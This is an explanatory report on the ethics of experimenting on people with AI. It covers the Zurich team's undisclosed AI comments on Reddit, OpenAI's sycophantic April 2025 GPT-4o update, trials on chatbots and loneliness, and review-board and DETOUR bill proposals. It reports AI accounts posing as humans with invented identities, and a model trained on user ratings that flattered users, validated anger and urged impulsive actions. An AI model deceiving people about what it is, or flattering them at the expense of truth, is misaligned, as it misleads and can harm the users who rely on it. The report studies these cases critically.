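The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing data collection. They apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the importance of the subject had made it necessary. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, apologize, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university replied that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It said it could not legally prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate given their value.

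The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic.

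Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, told The Atlantic that Facebook's emotion experiment seemed minor compared with the Zurich experiment, which "felt a lot more personal". Facebook's experiment had involved hundreds of times as many people, but the Zurich accounts lied to individuals in conversation. The number of people affected is evidently a poor guide to how wronged people feel.

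The faculty's ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. Reddit said it would do more to verify that its users are human (Marketplace, *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns*, 2025). Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether the university or the individuals were responsible. By December 2026, neither Reddit nor the university appeared to have announced how the legal demands or the internal investigation ended.

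The university's warning is hard to reconcile with its statement that none of its researchers or students were engaged in the project when it ran. It is unclear whether the person warned was the lead researcher who had left. If so, the warning probably had little practical effect.

### Whether telling people would have spoiled the test

The researchers argued in their defence that malicious users of AI do not announce themselves, so a realistic test needs people who do not know AI is being used. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. This argument is serious, because someone told to expect an AI persuader may well be more guarded than someone who comes across one in an ordinary discussion.

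But people can consent without knowing every detail, as the volunteers in the feed experiments did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part without being told whether each conversation partner was a human or an AI. Researchers can also study false claims while protecting participants better than the Zurich team did. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented after being warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving.

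Both designs still involve people who know they are in an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came closer to everyday life. For eight weeks, some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 SD. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

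Kalla's result partly supports the Zurich team, because it suggests that open tests can give a misleading picture of covert persuasion. The two treatments also differed in intensity, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap. But Kalla apparently tested covert persuasion on people who had joined a study. Seeking consent would have kept the Zurich team from studying strangers on a public forum who believe that everyone there is human. This would have made the study less realistic, but the loss would have been much smaller than the researchers implied when they said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

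The moderators also mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Using a copy avoids experimenting on anyone without consent, but it cannot show how a poster would have responded to a new argument.

### Whether a forum can consent as a group

The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, thinks they were entitled to refuse. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she explains that researchers who work in a community need the consent of its authority. The rule was originally meant for rural communities, but she also applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration first, and to Reddit, where the moderators are the authority.

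Moderators are volunteers whom most of the 3.8 million members did not choose, so they cannot plausibly agree to deception on each member's behalf. They can still refuse it by enforcing a rule that members accept when they join, just as a head teacher can keep researchers out of a school without being able to consent for every pupil. Their permission is best treated as an extra requirement that leaves the question of individual consent open.

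This requirement also covers a harm that individual consent misses. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, the forum gets worse even for members who never saw an AI comment. Letting the thousand or so posters withdraw their data would not restore that trust.

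A veto also has drawbacks. Moderators could use it to block research into their own conduct, or into a forum that organizes harassment. Those cases call for an exception, which an independent board could grant if the researchers explained why they could not seek permission. The Zurich team had no such reason. The r/changemyview moderators objected to researchers manipulating members without asking, but one moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to help researchers who approached it first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies.

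A reader commenting on the same article drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok to suggest a compromise: the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research, without saying when or where. The reader expected most members to say no. Although that would have been inconvenient for the researchers, expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

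### What a binding review board would have changed

An American institutional review board could have made the Zurich committee's three recommendations conditions of approval. It could have blocked the study until the moderators gave permission, and the Common Rule would have required the researchers to get the board's approval before switching to personalized arguments.

A board with full powers would not necessarily have insisted on prior consent. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) reports that James Fowler, one of the researchers behind Facebook's 2010 voting experiment, asked the board of the University of California, San Diego, to waive consent. He argued that the risk was minimal, that Facebook's users had already agreed to such studies, that asking so many people would be costly, and that asking might change how they behaved. The board granted the waiver. The article accepts only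 the last of these reasons and notes that the application treated loss of confidentiality as the main risk and omitted the possibility of changing an election result. Even a board with full powers can overlook a harm to the public if the application describes only risks to individuals.

The Zurich team could have made the same argument about behaviour, so a waiver was conceivable, but the board would have had to decide what conditions to attach. In *Article that will be interesting to you*, a message to a university mailing list, De Cristofaro (2025) wrote that any reasonable board would have wanted a convincing case that the deception was necessary, a proper explanation to participants afterwards, and a right to withdraw. Hurst would have required the moderators' authorization and a chance for participants to remove their data. The researchers planned to tell the forum once they had finished,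 but they did not offer individuals a chance to withdraw or remove their data.

The false identities would have been the hardest part to approve. Hurst says that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study as low-risk, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admits that she might not have foreseen it from the application. A language model can produce claims that its operators never planned, so a board that reads only the plan may miss the worst ones. The board could have asked to see a few hundred sample replies before the accounts began posting, and banned invented personal experience.

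Giving the ethics board binding powers would not have closed every gap. A university's board generally has authority over research by the university's staff and students, and the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. Outside a university, the Common Rule often does not apply either. The only remaining checks may then be the forum's rules and Reddit's power to ban accounts, and both depend on somebody noticing the AI comments. The researchers reported in their draft that no member of r/changemyview had ever raised a concern that the comments might be AI-generated.

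## Chatbots and users' feelings: the GPT-4o update and the trials

The Zurich accounts reached people one discussion at a time, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, reached all users within two days. It made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained how it had passed the company's checks, but published nothing about how users had felt. The best evidence on feelings comes from separate trials in which volunteers talked to chatbots, or stopped talking to them, for several weeks.

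### The update of 25 April 2025

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to behave like an assistant. In one stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The chatbot's personality depends partly on how much weight developers give each signal.

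OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

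OpenAI then ran automated tests on the new version, which the company calls offline evaluations, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

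The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' impressions.

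The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users early that year. OpenAI had not announced the update to users because it expected the change to be subtle. Its account does not mention asking the users in the A/B test for consent.

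OpenAI said the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". That describes the model's responses, but the company did not publish any measurement of users' mood, so outsiders can't tell whether the update left people angrier, happier or about the same.

### Why a test of approval passed the update

OpenAI's A/B tests compare versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. Suppose a user is furious with her sister and asks ChatGPT whether she should cut off contact. If the chatbot tells her that her anger is justified and the plan is brave, she may give the answer a thumbs-up and return an hour later to draft a message to her sister. Both count as successes in the test. If she regrets the message a week later, she is unlikely to go back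 and change her rating.

OpenAI also used thumbs-ups, alongside other measures, both to train the model and to test it. The model was therefore likely to do well on thumbs-ups whether or not it had become better for users.

Experiments confirm that people tend to like flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 Americans talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the affirming version, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk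 to. They were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

A company that tests a warm chatbot for only a few days would also overestimate how much people will like it later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points.

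Asking users about their mood at the end of each chat would probably not have caught the problem either. Throughout a longer, three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral or challenging one. A mood question could therefore have given OpenAI another favourable result. A useful check would include a follow-up days later, with questions about the rest of users' lives as well as the chat.

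### The checks OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try the model by hand, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would also let users opt in to an "alpha" phase and try a model before its release. Only the alpha phase involves anything like consent, and it does not change what happens to everyone else when the model comes out.

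OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, says the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. In OpenAI's own automated tests, an updated GPT-5 met the company's definition of desired behavior 97% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the August version. When outside clinicians judged answers on sensitive subjects, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

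These tests score what the model writes, which is easier to check before release than what users feel. They should catch a chatbot that encourages someone to give up their friends, but are less likely to catch one whose answers are all acceptable but leave people slightly lonelier after a month. OpenAI also did not say in its October announcement whether a behaviour test had ever stopped a release, which would be the best evidence that it had kept its main promise.

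OpenAI still cites user preference when it presents safety changes. When it introduced "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, it reported that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. That made the change easy to adopt, so we can learn little from it about what OpenAI does when users clearly prefer the less safe version.

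OpenAI's own researchers apparently still see a problem. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarizes a November 2026 New York Times report about a document that OpenAI did not publish but an employee shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, and the advice can inflame emotions instead of resolving them.

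### What flattery does to quarrels and friendships

Sycophancy is common in models from many companies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in the final version of their study, which *Science* published under the same title. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

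The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. That willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. The 10% figure is the best guide to ordinary use, because those participants knew the other person and remembered what had happened.

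Telling participants that a person, rather than an AI, had written the answer or changing the style from warm to machine-like made no significant difference to these results. So labelling a chatbot as AI or making it sound less friendly may do little to reduce this effect if the chatbot still takes the user's side.

These outcomes are judgments and intentions, not moods. The "dependence" in the title also refers to something fairly limited. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more willing to use it again, but the study didn't observe them forming a habit.

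The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to measuring lasting feelings. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. All three chatbots used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and differed only in how they handled the user's opinions. The researchers deliberately chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

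By the end of the trial, the sycophantic chatbot had not affected people's general emotional well-being differently from the other two. But its users were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent about as much time with others as before. The researchers suggest that an effortlessly understanding chatbot makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. They had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication by another team before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it is a harm that neither approval ratings nor mood questions after each chat would reveal.

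A review board at Stanford University approved this experiment, and all participants had consented. OpenAI's update gave a sycophantic GPT-4o to far more people without their consent.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

OpenAI had studied emotional dependence before it released the update. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI staff ran with the MIT Media Lab. The paper is dated 25 March 2025, one month before the update. OpenAI later admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release checks.

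In the trial, researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. At the end, the researchers compared scores for loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

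| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day with the chatbot | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are very small. The neutral voice reduced loneliness by about 0.05 SD if the figures are points on the four-point loneliness scale, or by 0.04 SD if they are already standardized. The analysis also holds daily time spent using the chatbot constant, although the assigned version affected it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the comparison,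 so the apparent advantage of voice is uncertain.

The link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Participants decided how long to talk, and people having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards. The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it, because every group used it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, which the researchers say might be due to holidays or the season.

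The assigned topics changed what people talked about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports other results from the trial, classed 43.1% of conversations in the personal groups as emotional support, compared with 9.6% when people chose freely. A trial that assigns everyone to discuss their feelings therefore tests unusually emotional use.

Phang and colleagues published a companion study of everyday ChatGPT use. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence, without anyone reading them, and 4,076 users answered a survey. Most conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. These findings are useful for deciding whom to study, because an average across all users could easily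 miss a harm to that small group. But they can't show whether heavy use caused the dependence or resulted from it.

In a stronger test of tone, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Its five settings ranged from cold and formal to one in which it joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. They recorded participants' mood just before and after each conversation, and their general emotional health at the beginning and end of the month.

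People felt 2.5 points out of 100 more positive after talking to the warmer, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot than to relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), though an effect of 0.02 SD in either direction would still fit that result. Warmth also made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, even though they found the chatbot less engaging. These effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was not much less warm than those.

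The topic of conversation affected emotional health more than the tone did. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional subjects ended the month 0.06 SD worse off than people assigned to discuss politics, a difference about the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook in 2020. This may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotions. The politics group ended up better off than a separate group that had only one conversation all month, while the emotional group ended up about the same as that group. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation group and the others, so this comparison is only suggestive.

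### Evidence that chatbots can help

Some experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared a companion chatbot with a general assistant and a more limited program, measuring loneliness before and after a 15-minute chat, and found that the companion reduced it. A short conversation can plausibly make someone feel less alone, much as warmth lifted mood in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but a measurement taken minutes later can't show that the relief lasts.

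*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a well-being tool at several universities, reports a more durable benefit. Over a semester, positive emotions increased among students with the tool, and their loneliness fell slightly faster than in the control group (a standardized effect of β = −0.03). The social benefit is tiny, but the trial is a reminder that a chatbot's purpose matters. This tool was designed to improve well-being, whereas OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly to please users.

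Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots suggest the opposite. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed such users over time and found that more intense use was associated with lower well-being later, even after adjusting for initial well-being. The paper attributes this to spending less time with other people, but in its figures that explains only about 0.02 of a total association of roughly 0.13, so most of the association has some other cause. Because people chose for themselves how much to use a companion, that cause might be a difference between heavy and light users that is unrelated to chatbots.

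### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can also test chatbots by taking them away, as Meta's 2020 study did with Facebook and Instagram. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, the study paid about half of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used their ChatGPT account on another device.

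Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the control group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD among the 442 participants who answered a further survey. People who gave up AI also saw others in person more often. This is surprising because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that people who can't ask a chatbot for a recipe or an idea ask a relative or colleague instead. In 7.7% of the written comments from people who had given up AI, they described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from it.

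The evidence is promising but not strong. The P value for the first loneliness result was 0.028. The researchers had preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, and a strict correction for testing both would require a P value below 0.025. They had also chosen a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. When a study of that size finds a much smaller effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high. It is also unclear whether the benefit grew after people went back to AI, because the 95% intervals, roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD and 0.03 to 0.30 SD, overlap substantially.

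Uneven dropout makes the results somewhat less certain. In the group that gave up AI for two weeks, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the control group had less money at stake. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being, but it does not rule one out. At the follow-up, emotional state was 0.08 SD better in the group that had given up AI, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. That range includes a benefit from giving up AI as large as that of leaving Facebook, as well as a small harm. The trial also can't isolate the effect of tone, because it removed flattering answers, useful answers and everything else at once.

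### Grief after a change of personality

Making a chatbot less flattering can also hurt people. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues of two updates that made chatbots more distant. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and users reportedly found GPT-5 colder and less sycophantic.

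The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and about 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

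The percentages count posts, and after an unwelcome update upset users post more while contented ones have no particular reason to post. The share of negative posts can therefore double even if the share of unhappy users does not. De Freitas also pointed out that Reddit users are not typical and that the words are not a diagnosis. Still, the timing and content of the posts make it hard to doubt that the updates distressed some people.

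This complicates the case for quick intervention. The Replika update followed a regulator's concern about children in Italy, but it also affected paying adults in other countries. OpenAI's change addressed a fault it had promised to correct. Both companies had good reasons, but their changes took away something that some users had come to rely on. OpenAI at least announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's maker gave no advance notice of its change. A company could also let attached users keep the old version for a while, or change it gradually, though this would be a bad idea if the old version was encouraging someone's delusions. Recent laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with other risks.

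### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI's most recent public estimates of how many users show signs of distress or attachment appear to date from October 2025. The company analysed conversations to estimate the share of weekly users who showed each sign. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
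|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people twice.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose that 0.10% of users have an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's software detects 80% of them, or 0.08% of all users. If the software also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, the total comes to 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged are false alarms. OpenAI makes the same general point, and warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve. The software can also miss people who are in distress but never mention it to a chatbot.

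Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Some people in any population of 800 million are suicidal or psychotic in a given week. Many may turn to ChatGPT because they already feel desperate, and it might help some of them. People cannot become emotionally attached to ChatGPT without using it, but the figure does not show whether they would otherwise have had closer friendships or been alone.

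OpenAI already runs A/B tests of new models, and it could learn much more by applying the same software to both groups and comparing the shares of users it flags. If users were assigned at random, a clear difference would come from the model, and false alarms would matter less as long as they were equally common in both groups. Suppose a new model raised the share showing signs of attachment from 0.15% to 0.18%. Across 800 million users, that would be another 240,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, OpenAI would need about 290,000 users in each group, or less than 0.1% of its weekly users in total. A test on a few thousand people would almost certainly miss it.

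## Review boards and consent for company experiments: Facebook's internal process and the DETOUR bill

The Common Rule would not require OpenAI to get anyone's approval before comparing two versions of ChatGPT on 290,000 users each, if the work received no federal funding. Any ethical review would be the company's own. Facebook set up its own review process after the outcry over its 2012 emotion experiment, and has described the process in more detail than most companies have described theirs.

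### Who reviews an experiment at Facebook

In October 2014 Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, announced that some studies would need an extra review before they could start. These were studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, studies of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, and work with academics. Schroepfer did not promise that Facebook would ask users for consent or tell them about the studies afterwards.

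In *Evolving the IRB*, a 2016 law journal article, Facebook employees Jackman and Kanerva describe the company's review process. They argue that companies should develop their own ethical guidelines because existing ones do not always address the problems industry researchers face. At Facebook, a proposal went first to a manager who knew the subject. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, the manager could approve it or send it to a standing committee of five employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy. Reviewers considered the likely benefits to society, users and Facebook, and the possible harms, especially to vulnerable people. They also asked whether users would expect such research and whether the researchers had protected people's data.

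This process would probably have caught the 2012 experiment because it was about emotion. It is less likely to catch a ranking test that aims to increase comments and makes people angrier as a side effect, because nobody would describe that proposal as a study of emotion. In addition, the manager who makes the first decision may want the study to go ahead.

Unlike an American institutional review board, Facebook's committee had no outside member. Its members' fields included communications, so it was well placed to spot studies that would embarrass Facebook. Such studies are often harmful too, but a harmful test carries little risk of embarrassment if nobody outside the company will ever hear about it. The Future of Privacy Forum is a think tank funded partly by technology companies. Its *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews* reports that Facebook consulted a wide range of experts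 on the process, and the forum's chief executive called the paper a valuable model for others.

Facebook has described its review procedure publicly, but it does not appear to have published how many proposals the committee has seen, how many it has rejected or what changes it has required. The company, now called Meta, does not appear to have published a comparable account since 2016, so it is unclear whether the committee still exists in the same form.

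Even a good committee of this kind would not make a company publish or act on what it learns. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about a 2019 Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then ended the project. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That is possible, since participants' expectations can affect their answers, but outsiders cannot check Meta's explanation without the data.

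### Review at Microsoft and the AI companies

Microsoft's research division built its own review system at about the same time as Facebook. Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, describes an ethics framework and a submission system for people who do research on the web. She points out that industry laboratories do not face the same requirements as universities and may have no review process.

The companies that make the most widely used chatbots do not appear to have published anything equivalent for tests of a model's tone. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed a council of eight outside experts on well-being and AI. The council advises the company, which keeps responsibility for its decisions, so it has about as much power over a release as the Zurich ethics committee had over the Reddit experiment. OpenAI's promise to let bad behaviour block a release is more useful, but it concerns what the model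 writes and does not cover when an experiment on users needs consent.

### From Calo's proposal to the DETOUR bill

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed company review boards before the emotion experiment became public. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), he observed that academics need approval to study people, while companies study their customers constantly, sometimes to exploit what they find. He suggested that companies form small internal committees, modelled on university boards, to review these studies against preset principles. He called the idea a thought experiment. Facebook's committee resembles the ones he described, and it shows the main weakness of voluntary boards: the company decides what the board sees and whether to keep the board.

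A bill in the US Senate would have made such boards compulsory. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), or DETOUR bill, in April 2019. Most of the publicity concerned "dark patterns", designs that trick people into giving up data, but the bill would also have regulated experiments. Amy Klobuchar and John Thune joined them for the 2021 and 2023 Senate versions, and the 2021 version had a companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

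All three Senate versions apply to any online service with more than 100 million authenticated users (roughly, people who log in) in a 30-day period, if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has jurisdiction over the company. The definition would cover ChatGPT as well as Facebook and Instagram, because it isn't limited to social networks. It wouldn't cover universities, small networks such as Bluesky, or most companion apps.

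A company above the threshold could not divide users into groups for an experiment without each user's consent, and agreement to general terms of service would not count. The company would also have to set up a review board with power to approve, change or reject each experiment. Versions of the bill differ on several points that matter for experiments on mood.

| Provision | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
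|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an experiment | Studies of users' actions and of mental states inferred from them | Much the same | Only studies whose interventions are designed to alter users' emotions |
| Who cannot give consent | Children under 13 | Children under 13 | Anyone under 17 |
| What participants learn, at least every 90 days | Any tests they were in that aimed to increase engagement or sales | The general purpose of any experiment they were in | The general purpose of any covered experiment they were in |
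| Right to leave after consenting | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Board's stated purpose | None | Protect users' welfare and privacy | Protect users' autonomy and privacy, and prevent manipulation, among other aims |

The 2023 version narrowed the definition of an experiment so far that it would exempt most company tests. It also dropped "welfare" from the board's purpose, an odd omission in a bill now limited to experiments on emotion. A board could read the ban on exploitative acts as covering distress, but the bill no longer requires it to consider how users will feel.

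The boards' independence is also uncertain. The company would appoint the members, and the sponsors' summary, *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023), calls the board "internal". The bill does not require an outside member. It leaves the FTC to write rules that protect boards from undue influence. Each company would have to send the FTC the board members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, and explain how the board can veto a study. The public would not automatically see this information.

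The FTC would treat a violation of the law as a breach of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices, so it could seek civil penalties for a first offence. The main difficulty with the Electronic Privacy Information Center's 2014 complaint over the emotion experiment was having to argue that Facebook had misled users about their data. Under the bill, running the experiment without consent would have been enough. The American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objects that the bill would massively extend the commission's authority. The objection is strongest against the first two versions, which could have made the FTC police every test of a headline or a button on the largest services.

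Under those versions, however, an association of large operators could register as a standards body, and the FTC could not act against a company that relied in good faith on the association's guidance. At least one of the association's directors would have to represent users and take no money from the industry. The 2023 version dropped the association and assigned the job of writing guidance to federal agencies.

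The bill never reached a vote. LegiScan's *US SB2708* (2023) shows no action on the last version after the Senate referred it to committee on 27 July 2023, and *DETOUR Act* (2023), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. As of December 2026, the sponsors did not appear to have reintroduced it.

### The bill applied to a feed and a chatbot

If Facebook repeated the 2012 experiment by hiding some positive posts from half of a sample, every version of the bill would cover the experiment. Under the 2023 text, Facebook could argue that it only wanted to measure how people wrote. That argument would probably fail, because Facebook would be filtering posts by emotional tone to see whether readers' emotions changed to match.

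Under the DETOUR bill, Facebook would need express consent from everyone in the sample, including the control group. It could not include anyone under 17, because the bill does not recognize their consent or provide for a parent's. If Facebook discovered that it lacked someone's consent, it would have two business days to get consent or delete that person's data. The review board would have to approve the plan but, unlike a university board, could not waive consent, so a company would face a stricter rule than a university psychologist doing the same experiment.

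A change to a chatbot's tone is harder to classify. If a company gives 1% of users a more flattering version and compares thumbs-up ratings, the test is an experiment under the 2019 and 2021 texts and needs consent, because the company is studying what users do. The 2023 text covers the test if the company designed the change to make lonely users feel better, but probably not if it designed the change to produce more helpful answers and higher ratings, even if the flattery inflames users' anger.

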